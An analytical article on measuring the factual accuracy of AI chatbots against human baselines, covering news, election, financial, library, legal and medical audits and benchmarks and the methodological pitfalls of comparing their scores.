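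Models that can search the web are now usually accurate. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified* that models with search tools got nearly perfect scores on their cleaned version of SimpleQA. They recommend this version only for testing what models can recall without help.

To make the cleaned version, Haas and colleagues first removed near-duplicates and rebalanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then removed another 145, or 12%, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That 12% is not the error rate of the original key, because the earlier steps favored questions that several leading models got wrong, and a faulty key is one reason every model gets a question wrong. If 3% of a key is faulty, and models fail all of those questions and half of the sound ones, about 6% of the questions they fail will have a faulty key. They also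 removed questions for conflicts that the OpenAI audit might have let pass.

When Haas and colleagues removed the 145 questions, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, rose from 54.0% to 56.5%. The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions, but the two were nearly equal for this model because it attempted almost every question. Its score rose further, to 58.4%, when they also accepted approximate answers to numerical questions. Under the old rule, an answer of 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was marked wrong because the answer key listed 8,282.

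Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly, and the score fell back to 55.6%, almost the same as the 55.1% on the original set. The totals are similar because the better answer key raised the score and the harder set of questions lowered it.

Another way to find faulty answers is to re-examine the cases where people and an AI system disagree. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind did this for SAFE, an AI system that checks individual claims by searching the web. They compared its verdicts with those of paid human annotators, investigated a sample of the disputed claims, and found that SAFE was right more often than the annotators in that sample. If they had used the annotators' verdicts as the answer key, they would have counted SAFE's correct verdicts in those disputes as errors. But re-examining only the disputes misses claims on which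 SAFE and the annotators made the same mistake. Finding those requires rechecking a random sample that includes cases where everyone agreed, as OpenAI did with its 1,000 questions.

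## Audits of AI answers that report no human score

Since 2025, several organisations have audited chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions that people also ask newspapers, public offices and advisers. Three of the main audits report faults in 45%, 29% and 57% of the answers. None of them gave the same questions to people, so the results don't show whether people would have answered better. In July 2026, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg asked whether the research cited in a WIRED article on AI search had measured human error on the same task.

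The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, mostly covers facts that British residents might need. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tests answers to American voters' questions. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports an audit by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advice firms.

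| Audit | Questions | Systems | Graders | Answers | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBU | 30 on the news, in 14 languages | Free versions of 4 assistants | 271 journalists | 2,709 | 45% had a significant problem |
| Full Fact | 22, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support | Several leading chatbots | Full Fact's own team | Repeated daily for ten weeks | "Mixed" |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 20 for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish | 6 models | Seven analysts, with AI help | 2,400 | 29% of 900 English answers to ordinary voter questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate |
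| Saturn, reported by Randall | 121 on money, each asked five times | 17 current models | Not named in Randall's article | More than 10,000 | 57% were wrong or incomplete |

### News answers graded by broadcasters

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. They chose questions their audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

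The 45% mostly reflects problems other than false statements. Significant sourcing problems, such as a missing link or one that didn't support the claim beside it, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%. Gemini accounts for much of the difference between these two rates, since 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. All four were within a few points of each other on accuracy.

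As in the tests of help lines, the results depended heavily on which questions were asked. Sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

These results describe products that have since changed. ChatGPT's free version then ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced by the time the report came out. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in its account of an EBU event.

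### Why 45% of answers can't be ranked against 48% of stories

The closest human study is Maier's audit of American newspapers, which found factual errors in 48% of stories. The two figures don show whether AI assistants are more reliable than newspapers, because the assistants' 45% includes missing links and poor context, which aren't factual errors, and excludes minor inaccuracies, which made up most of what Maier's sources reported.

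EBU's published counts allow a closer match. Adding up the four assistants' ratings for general factual accuracy gives these totals.

| Journalists' rating | Answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant inaccuracies | 464 | 17.1% |
| Minor inaccuracies only | 840 | 31.0% |
| Completely accurate | 1,364 | 50.4% |
| Don't know | 41 | 1.5% |

By this count, 48.1% of the answers contained some inaccuracy. The newspaper figure is almost the same, but it includes misquotations, which Maier counted as factual errors and the journalists rated separately. The journalists found problems with quotations in 419 answers. Including those would put the share between 48% and 64%, depending on how many were also inaccurate in other ways.

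Even if the percentages matched exactly, AI answers and newspaper stories might not be equally accurate. If AI answers contain half as many checkable claims as newspaper stories, the same 48% means AI answers have about twice as many errors per claim.

The graders also differed in knowledge and motive. Maier's sources could correct only what they knew about, while the journalists could look up every claim, so the newspaper audit probably missed more errors. But the journalists worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, and the EBU report warns that assistants may be diverting people from publishers. The journalists didn't know which assistant had produced an answer, but they could still have judged all four harshly. Project teams checked that there was clear evidence for each significant problem, which makes the 17% more trustworthy than the 31%.

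More than a third of the inaccurate AI answers (464 of 1,304) had an error that could materially mislead, whereas Maier's sources rated the seriousness of the average newspaper error at 2.8 on a seven-point scale. The assistants' errors may have been more serious, but this evidence is weak because people in different roles made the two judgments on different scales.

A fair comparison would need reporters to write short answers to the same 30 questions, and journalists to grade them alongside the AI answers without knowing which was which. Researchers could also copy the newspaper method and send AI answers to the people and organisations named in them. For example, Merseyside Police began a new murder investigation while the appeal of the man convicted of the murder was under way, but ChatGPT wrote that they had reopened the case after a court cleared him. The police would have noticed the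 mistake at once, and the BBC journalist who graded the answer thought an error like that would lead to a formal complaint.

Forum AI's 2026 audit of news answers, *Introducing NewsBench*, uses a unit closer to Maier's: the share of answers with at least one verifiable factual error. That share was about 30% overall, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Forum AI used AI models as graders, after calibrating them to match experts' evaluations. The 9% can't be compared with Maier's 48% without knowing how long the answers were and how many errors the AI graders missed.

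The failure rate in the same audit depends on what counts as a failure. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but just under 36% contained a factual error.

### Voters' questions and public services

The audit by de la Fuente and colleagues has better human counterparts because its questions have official answers. After consulting current and former election officials, they wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states, on matters such as postal voting and identification. They compiled an answer key from official sources and included any deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. They rated an answer incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, such as a rejected ballot.

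In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. A voter would get higher or lower accuracy than this average, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the average share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, mainly because the models more often left out a necessary detail.

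For each state, the researchers also asked five leading questions that assumed a false or misleading claim. The models refuted the claim in 91% of the English answers and affirmed it in about 1%. An AI model graded these answers, and analysts checked a 5% sample by hand.

The closest human study is GAO's 2006 test of the Medicare help line, where auditors also asked about official rules and separated incomplete answers from wrong ones. Staff answered about two-thirds of the calls accurately and completely, and gave wrong answers to 18%. The chatbots' figures of 71% and 12% are slightly better, but the questions were different, and those about drug plans may be harder or easier than those about postal votes. A direct comparison would require callers to put the same 150 questions to election offices in the same ten states in the same month, and the same analysts to grade the replies.

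Several features of the audit make its result hard to generalise. The researchers picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or election controversies, where models were more likely to be out of date. They asked each question once per model and language, although a model can answer the same question differently the next time. They tested five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps voters use, so some safeguards may have been missing.

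Full Fact dealt with the second problem by asking its questions every day for ten weeks. It judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current, and several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

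GAO's 2004 Medicare test is the nearest human equivalent, since its auditors asked each question 70 times. To match Full Fact's design, researchers would need to call the relevant help lines repeatedly with the 22 questions and grade the staff's answers on all five criteria. They could also pose as members of the public and ask the responsible agencies a random sample of questions from CitizenQuery-UK, an open benchmark on British public services released by the Open Data Institute (ODI).

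### Financial answers under an all-or-nothing rule

Saturn failed any answer that lacked a required figure, rule, warning or deadline. This rule can turn fairly good answers into a low score. Suppose the key for a question has eight required items and a chatbot includes each of them with a probability of 90%. If the omissions are independent, the chatbot passes

0.9^8 = 43%

of the time. Saturn's average pass rate was also 43%. The number of required items per question may have been quite different from eight, but the example shows that a 57% failure rate is compatible with chatbots getting most of the details right.

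Randall's breakdown of the failures supports the same conclusion. Of all failures, 18.4% lacked figures, limits or deadlines, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Together, these make up about 32% of all answers. Of all answers, about 5% had made-up rules or outdated guidance, and about 21% had other failures that could be wrong or incomplete. If each failed answer belongs to only one category, between 5% and 25% of all answers were wrong. These figures do not support the article's headline that chatbots give wrong answers most of the time.

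Accuracy was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 61% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Saturn has a commercial interest in general-purpose chatbots looking unsuitable for financial advice, which is a reason to want independent grading.

Which?, a British consumer organisation, used a more forgiving method, in which experts marked chatbots' answers to money questions out of 100. Gemini scored 90 for explaining equity release, a way for homeowners to borrow against their house. An answer that scored 90 could still fail Saturn's test if it left out one required warning.

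GAO's 2004 test of the Medicare phone lines for medical providers is the human study with the most similar grading. It found that 4% of replies were correct and complete and 42% were partly correct or incomplete. Strict grading evidently produces low scores for people too, but questions about doctors' billing rules are a poor substitute for questions about pensions and mortgages. A suitable study would give Saturn's 121 questions to financial advisers and grade their answers under the same rule. It would also need a baseline for people who can't afford an adviser and may rely on a web search or a relative instead.

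### Closed-book tests that count non-answers

Benchmarks of short questions make it easier to separate wrong answers from non-answers. AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues, contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which an AI system wrote from academic and industry sources. Correct answers raise its overall score, which runs from −100 to 100, and wrong answers lower it. Refusals carry no penalty, so a model with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers scores 0. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0.

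GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, in figures that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, with wrong answers to 17% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Its accuracy was at most 57%, so it gave false answers to between about 7% and 17% of all questions.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. By June, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model can reach 1% by refusing almost every question it would otherwise get wrong, even if that means refusing nearly every question on the test.

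The same formula gives 64% for Hernon and McClure's librarians, because they provided wrong data in 96 of their 149 failures. Other groups of librarians have very different rates.

| | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernon and McClure's librarians | 62% | 25% | 64% |
| Maryland librarians, original grading | 55% | 6% | 13% |
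| Paskoff's medical librarians | 63% | 4% | 10% |
| Agosto and Anderton's librarians | 94% | 6% | 88% |

Agosto and Anderton's librarians have the worst figure in the last column because they failed on only eight calls and gave a wrong answer on seven of them. Someone phoning them was still much less likely to hear something false than someone visiting Hernon and McClure's librarians. There is therefore no single human hallucination rate to compare a model against.

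The librarians could look things up, whereas a model without search can't find a fact it didn't learn in training. Even if the questions had been the same, the librarians' 62% and GPT-5.5's 57% wouldn't show who knew more.

The effect of tools on the hallucination rate is less clear. Someone answering from memory may realize they don't know and say so. A librarian who finds an outdated figure in a reference book has little reason to doubt it, so the failures that remain after a search may mostly be confident wrong answers. Instructions probably matter too, since the benchmark encourages models to abstain when unsure, while the librarians may have felt pressure to give the visitor an answer.

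Models do much better on short factual questions when they can search. Haas and colleagues reported nearly perfect scores with search on SimpleQA Verified in 2025, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools also helped on Google's own benchmark. De la Fuente and colleagues also left web search on for their more recent election audit. GPT-5.5 scored 89% on voters' questions in that audit, which is a better figure to compare with a help line than its 57% on AA-Omniscience, because help-line staff can look things up too. When the six audited models cited no source, which the researchers think probably meant they hadn't searched, only about a third of their answers were complete.

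### Finding faults without a human comparison

Sandberg's question is a serious objection to any claim that people should rely on chatbots less than on the alternatives. The EBU makes such a claim when it concludes that assistants are "still not a reliable way to access and consume news". It acknowledges that news organisations occasionally make the same type of error, but says they have robust processes for correcting them. Maier's later study doesn't support this for American newspapers, which corrected only about 2% of flawed stories. Public broadcasters may do better, but their errors would have to be measured to find out.

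The objection is much weaker against an audit meant to find problems to fix. In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave 4 November 2026 as the date of the American elections, which were on 3 November. A voter who believed either answer would have arrived a day late, and Meta could correct the error without knowing how often county clerks make the same one.

An audit can also use an earlier version of the same product as its baseline. The BBC first tested the assistants in December 2024. By the second round, the share of answers to the BBC's questions that had a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%, but the share with a significant inaccuracy had fallen only from 31% to 25%. The comparisons are rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round, but they suggest that developers made more progress on other problems than on accuracy.

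A human comparison would still help find the cause of some faults. Five of the six models said that Arizona voters whose signature officials couldn't verify had five business days after the election to fix the problem, but the deadline had since changed to five calendar days. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find, since all the models did fairly badly on Arizona. If people searching the web also gave the old deadline, that would support this explanation, and the state could help both voters and chatbots by updating its website. If most people found the current deadline, more of the problem would be for the models' developers to fix.

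AI answers can also be compared with search engines instead of people. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims about fake content circulating online, but its analysis doesn't show whether users would have been better off with a search engine. Two days later, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The testers questioned chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on uncritically, while the AI summaries above the search results did worse.

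## Studies that gave people and AI the same questions

The most reliable way to compare the accuracy of people and an AI system is to give both the same questions and grade them by the same rule. Few researchers have done this with factual questions. In those studies, librarians clearly beat an early version of ChatGPT, AI products scored higher than lawyers on legal research in 2025, and members of the public did no better on medical scenarios with a chatbot than with their usual sources.

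*Beyond the Algorithm* (Yang and Mason, 2024) used questions that people had sent to a university library. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, covers legal research. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on common misconceptions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with British adults.

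| Study | People | Their time and tools | AI systems | People's result | AI's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and Mason | University librarians | Those of an ordinary working day | An early ChatGPT | Markedly better | Markedly worse |
| Lin and colleagues | One outside researcher | About 2 minutes a question, with the internet | GPT-3, without the internet | 94% true | 58% true |
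| Vals AI | Lawyers from one US firm | About 23 minutes a question, any tool except generative AI | Four products, July 2025 | 71% of accuracy points | About 80% of accuracy points |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 British adults | Their usual sources, mostly web searches | Three models from 2024 | About 43% chose the right level of care | 56% alone, under 44.2% when people used them |

### Librarians and ChatGPT

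Yang and Mason randomly picked 30 of the questions that Rider University's libraries received in June and July 2023, about a third of the total. They compared ChatGPT's answers with the librarians' for accuracy, relevance and friendliness, and found that the librarians did markedly better. The librarians had answered the questions as part of their normal work, so this baseline reflects their everyday performance.

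One clear problem was that ChatGPT didn't know the library's policies and practices, which a new librarian also wouldn't know before reading the staff manual. The result reasonably measures what Rider's users would have got from an unmodified ChatGPT, but it's weak evidence about who is more accurate on general facts. The sample is also small, and Yang was a reference librarian at Rider, so at least one grader was judging colleagues.

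Later library studies have mostly graded chatbots without grading librarians. Shen's *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions* reviews a 2025 study by Whitfield and Yang, who put 28 more questions from Rider's users to four chatbots and rated the answers on accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness. Gemini scored highest, with 592 of 1,120 possible points (53%), and Copilot scored lowest, with 433 (39%). Nobody knows whether librarians would have scored higher, and a librarian who gave a correct one-line answer might well have lost points for instructiveness.

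Lai's *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?* came closer to a comparison. Lai gave the free version of ChatGPT available in February 2023 all 58 questions that a music library at McGill University had received by email over six months. Nine of the answers (16%) were entirely accurate, 28 mixed correct and incorrect information, and 21 contained nothing correct.

The library's staff had answered the same emails, but Lai used their answers only as a guide to what was correct. One user asked for a recording of a Mozart quintet that a friend had heard on the radio and associated with McGill. ChatGPT claimed that the performers were a student ensemble at the university. A member of staff realized that the friend might have meant the clarinettist Anthony McGill, and suggested his recording of the piece. That answer is impressive, but we can't tell from one example how often the staff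 were right. Lai suggests that future studies grade staff by the same rubric.

Two other studies also focus on the tools. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools to Voice Assistants Using Reference Interactions* (Wheatley and Hervieux, 2024) graded AI answers to 25 questions based on ones librarians had received, and found that the answers were not always accurate. *Chatbots for Reference Services in Academic Libraries* (Liu, 2026) tested 31 chatbots that libraries around the world had deployed.

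### When librarians' answers are the key

Medical librarians at Vanderbilt University answer questions from doctors and other clinicians by summarizing published research. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025) had librarians pick out the critical points in the summaries for 216 of these questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same questions in March and April 2024 and checked whether its answers made the same points. It made all of them in 83.3% of its answers, some in 16.2%, and none in 0.5%.

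The librarians would have scored 100% because their own answers were the key. If a librarian had missed an important trial that GPT-4 found, GPT-4 would have got no credit for it and might have lost credit for reaching a different conclusion. Blasingame and colleagues also left out questions for which the librarian had found no answer in the literature.

The design was also lenient to GPT-4 because nobody checked the claims it added to the librarians' points, so an answer could count as correct and still contain false statements. In a sample of 66 answers, the librarians could confirm the existence of only 60 of the 162 references. The 83.3% therefore measures how often GPT-4 covered what the librarians had considered important, rather than its accuracy.

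In its next study, *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026), the same team stopped treating librarians' summaries as the answer key. They had chatbots write 45 clinical questions. Between January and April 2025, they collected a summary for each question from a librarian and from each of five chatbots, making 225 pairs of librarian and chatbot summaries to compare.

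| Result of the comparison | Pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both made the same points | 47 | 20.9% |
| They agreed, but the librarian made additional points | 81 | 36.0% |
| They agreed, but the chatbot made additional points | 19 | 8.4% |
| They agreed, but each made points that the other didn't | 51 | 22.7% |
| They disagreed on at least one point | 27 | 12.0% |

The scores would depend heavily on whose summaries were used as the answer key. Based on these counts, the chatbots would have covered everything in a key written by the librarians 29% of the time (47 + 19 of 225), while the librarians would have covered everything in one written by the chatbots 57% of the time (47 + 81 of 225).

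The first study required only the points that librarians had judged critical, while this calculation requires every point on a longer list, so the drop from 83.3% to 29% doesn't mean that chatbots got worse between 2024 and 2025. The librarians scored 57% partly because their summaries were longer, averaging 1,668 words, while the chatbots' averaged between 286 and 497. The team's librarians have typically needed about eight hours for a summary, far more than a help desk could spend on a question.

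Nobody determined which side was right in the 27 disagreements. In the only case where the two summaries agreed on nothing, ChatGPT had cited a source for the opposite of the librarian's view, and other chatbots described ChatGPT's view as one of several in the literature. The raters also knew which summary came from a chatbot, and one rater in each pair had written the librarian's summary.

### Lawyers and legal research tools

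The first prominent audit of legal AI products, described in Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), had no human comparison. Researchers wrote more than 200 queries to probe the products' weaknesses, including questions with false premises and questions about recent changes in the law. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so more than 34% of the time. The researchers also counted an answer as a hallucination if it described the law correctly but cited a source that didn't support it. Lawyers make both kinds of mistake, but the audit didn't measure how often they would on these queries.

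Vals AI has since compared legal AI products with lawyers in two reports. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, the first covered seven tasks and used lawyers from Cognia Law, a legal services company. The second, from October 2025, covered legal research, which is closer to answering factual questions. Several large law firms contributed 200 questions about American law and reference answers to them.

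A US law firm supplied lawyers who had legal research experience. They had two weeks to answer the questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. In July 2025, Vals AI put the same questions to three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT, which could search the web. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without being told who or what had produced it.

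The lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products between 74% and 78%. Accuracy counts for 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the lawyers scored 71% on accuracy alone and the AI products about 80%. It also reports that the lawyers took about 23 minutes a question, while the products took seconds or minutes.

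The lawyers' 71% is the share of possible points they earned, so it doesn't mean they were wrong 29% of the time. Graders gave three points to a correct answer with at most minor omissions, two to a correct answer with small flaws, one to a correct answer with serious flaws, and none to a wrong or missing answer. A lawyer could score 67% by getting two points for every answer, with none wrong, or by getting three points for 67 out of 100 answers and none for the other 33.

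Vals AI found that the lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products, even though the lawyers' average score was lower. The lawyers may therefore have given wrong answers less often. The difference in wrong answers is uncertain, though, because some of the products' zeros were technical failures. Counsel Stack returned nothing four times and Midpage three times. Still, someone who can tolerate an incomplete answer but not a false one might reasonably prefer the lawyers.

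The lawyers lost many points by being brief. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations and trade associations. The lawyers cited the definition in the relevant act and one court ruling but didn't explain the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers' reply might have satisfied a partner asking a colleague informally, but a client who ran a trade association would have needed the exceptions.

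On other questions, the lawyers did better because they understood the context. One was about California's remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized this as a securities question and scored 100%. Some AI products answered it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points, and that the lawyers' average margin was 9 points on the questions they won. These margins are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. If the lawyers had won all of the other 50 questions by 9 points, the AI products' average lead would still be

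(150 × 31 − 50 × 9) / 200 = 21 points,

and not the 5 to 9 points that the overall scores imply. The margins may come from a different way of averaging. Until Vals AI explains the difference, the overall scores are a safer guide to the size of the lead.

The choice of products probably favoured AI. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and LawNext reports that vLex did so. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part. Companies that expect a poor result have a reason to decline or withdraw, so the 80% may be higher than the average for the products that lawyers use. No similar filter applied to the lawyers. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participating company is its customer.

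Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* points out that most of the questions seemed to be direct rather than open-ended or interpretive, and that nobody could refine an answer. Vals AI also didn't allow follow-up questions, which a lawyer would normally ask a client. All participants, including ChatGPT, got a hint about which jurisdiction's law to search. The results are good evidence that, for routine research in 2025, AI products could give more complete answers than a lawyer working for about 23 minutes without AI, but they are much weaker evidence about difficult legal problems.

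### Human scores on AI benchmarks

Developers of AI benchmarks sometimes report a "human" score that comes from very few people. For example, the human score on TruthfulQA, which AI developers have often cited, comes from one person.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues recruited an outside researcher to answer 250 of them, with internet access and a suggested time of two minutes each. They graded 94% of the researcher's answers as true. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, scored 58%.

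The researcher's 94% and GPT-3's 58% include non-answers such as "No comment", which counted as true, so these scores don't measure accuracy in the ordinary sense. When only answers that were both true and informative counted, the researcher scored 87% and GPT-3 scored 21%, which widens the human lead from 36 points to 66.

With 250 questions, chance variation in the choice of questions would move the researcher's 94% by about three points either way. That margin doesn't account for differences between people, so the 94% is best read as the score of one well-equipped person. Someone without research training, or without the internet, could have scored far lower, particularly on questions that Lin and colleagues wrote because people get them wrong.

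The choice of questions also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues wrote questions, tested them on GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them, using what they had learned about the model's failures. They were open about this, since their purpose was to expose a weakness. Still, a 36-point gap on such questions greatly overstates the gap on questions people generally ask.

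The researcher's error rate may also have been below 6%. Lin and colleagues used the researcher's disagreements with their answer key both as the human error rate and as a rough check on the key. If some of those disagreements were faults in the key, the human baseline should be above 94%. A second researcher, who chose between a true and a false answer for 100 questions, disagreed with the key on 7%.

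The AI score is out of date because GPT-3 dates from 2020. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned them in training. Even without that advantage, a model that scored above 94% today would have beaten only one person's score.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes a larger human comparison. The answers to its questions are easy to verify but very hard to find on the web. OpenAI gave the questions to trainers who hadn't written them, barred AI assistance, and let them give up on a question after two hours. The trainers gave up on most of them. The question writers had checked that existing models failed and that a few simple searches didn't find the answer, so the questions were selected to be hard for both people and models. Leading models now answer most of the questions correctly, far more than the trainers did. But BrowseComp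 tests persistence in searching, and few help desk users have a question that would take two hours to research.

### The public with and without a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom would otherwise have searched the web or relied on what they already knew. Bean and colleagues measured how well people assess medical scenarios using those sources, and whether a chatbot helps. Their study is the clearest measurement of the ordinary user as a baseline, although it tests judgment as well as factual knowledge.

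Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Between August and October 2024, each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a level of care, and named the conditions they had considered. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, most often that of the National Health Service.

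Bean and colleagues also gave the full text of the scenarios to the three models without a human user.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | About 48% at most | About 43% |

The 48% is an estimate from the published odds ratio. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using models. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the model users' 34.5% success rate gives odds of 0.345 / 0.655 = 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives the control group odds of 0.93, or a success rate of 48%.

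The models alone were about twice as likely to name a relevant condition as the control group, who used their usual sources. But people who used the same models were significantly less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, and no better at choosing the right level of care. A health service that looked only at the models' own results might have overestimated how much a chatbot would help the public.

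The models' advantage disappeared during the conversations. On average, their replies included a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. People often left out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never mentioned any further symptoms.

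The drop between the conversation and the final answer was at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models often answered without finding out enough, whereas a librarian who hears a vague question asks what the person needs to know. People then had to choose among several possibilities.

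Small differences in wording could also change the models' advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the models' advantage when they worked alone. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so listing more conditions improved the chance of success. People named only 1.33 conditions on average. On the level of care, where everyone had to choose one of five options, the models' lead over the control group was only about 13 points, ranging from 6 for Llama 3 to 22 for GPT-4o.

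Participants received £2.25 each, and the illness wasn't their own. Someone with a frightening headache would probably read the answers more carefully and ask more questions. Low effort could therefore have reduced all the human scores, but it can't easily explain why people with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming conditions, because both groups had the same pay and scenarios.

A more important limitation is the age of the models. Newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but Bean and colleagues say it's uncertain whether higher scores for models alone will help real users. Their other tests suggest caution. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. When AI models played the patients instead, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time,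 far more often than real people did. Their scores for individual scenarios had no relationship to real people's scores on this task.

An evaluation of a public chatbot therefore needs real users. It should compare how they score with the chatbot against a baseline of how they would score without it. Doctors might have scored much higher than either group, but Bean and colleagues used doctors only to write the scenarios and the answer key, so the experiment doesn't provide a score for them.

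### Reporting how people took the test

Many of these weaknesses would matter less if every study described its human participants in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how much time they had, and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also include a margin of error, explain how they motivated participants to do well, and report how long a typical question took.

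In the standard's invented example of a good report, fifteen experts with doctorates each have eight hours, earn $200 an hour, and can win a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. They spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question. These conditions would produce a high baseline, which suits a test of whether AI can match experts. Paying the public that much to look up their symptoms would produce an unrealistic baseline for a health chatbot.

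Bean and colleagues report nearly all of this information, including the pay and how many people dropped out. Vals AI describes the lawyers' tools, deadline and experience, but doesn't say how many lawyers took part. If only two or three answered all 200 questions, the 71% could reflect their habits, such as writing short answers, more than the accuracy of lawyers in general.

Leaving out human scores can change how a result looks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three leading models from spring 2025. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the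 others.

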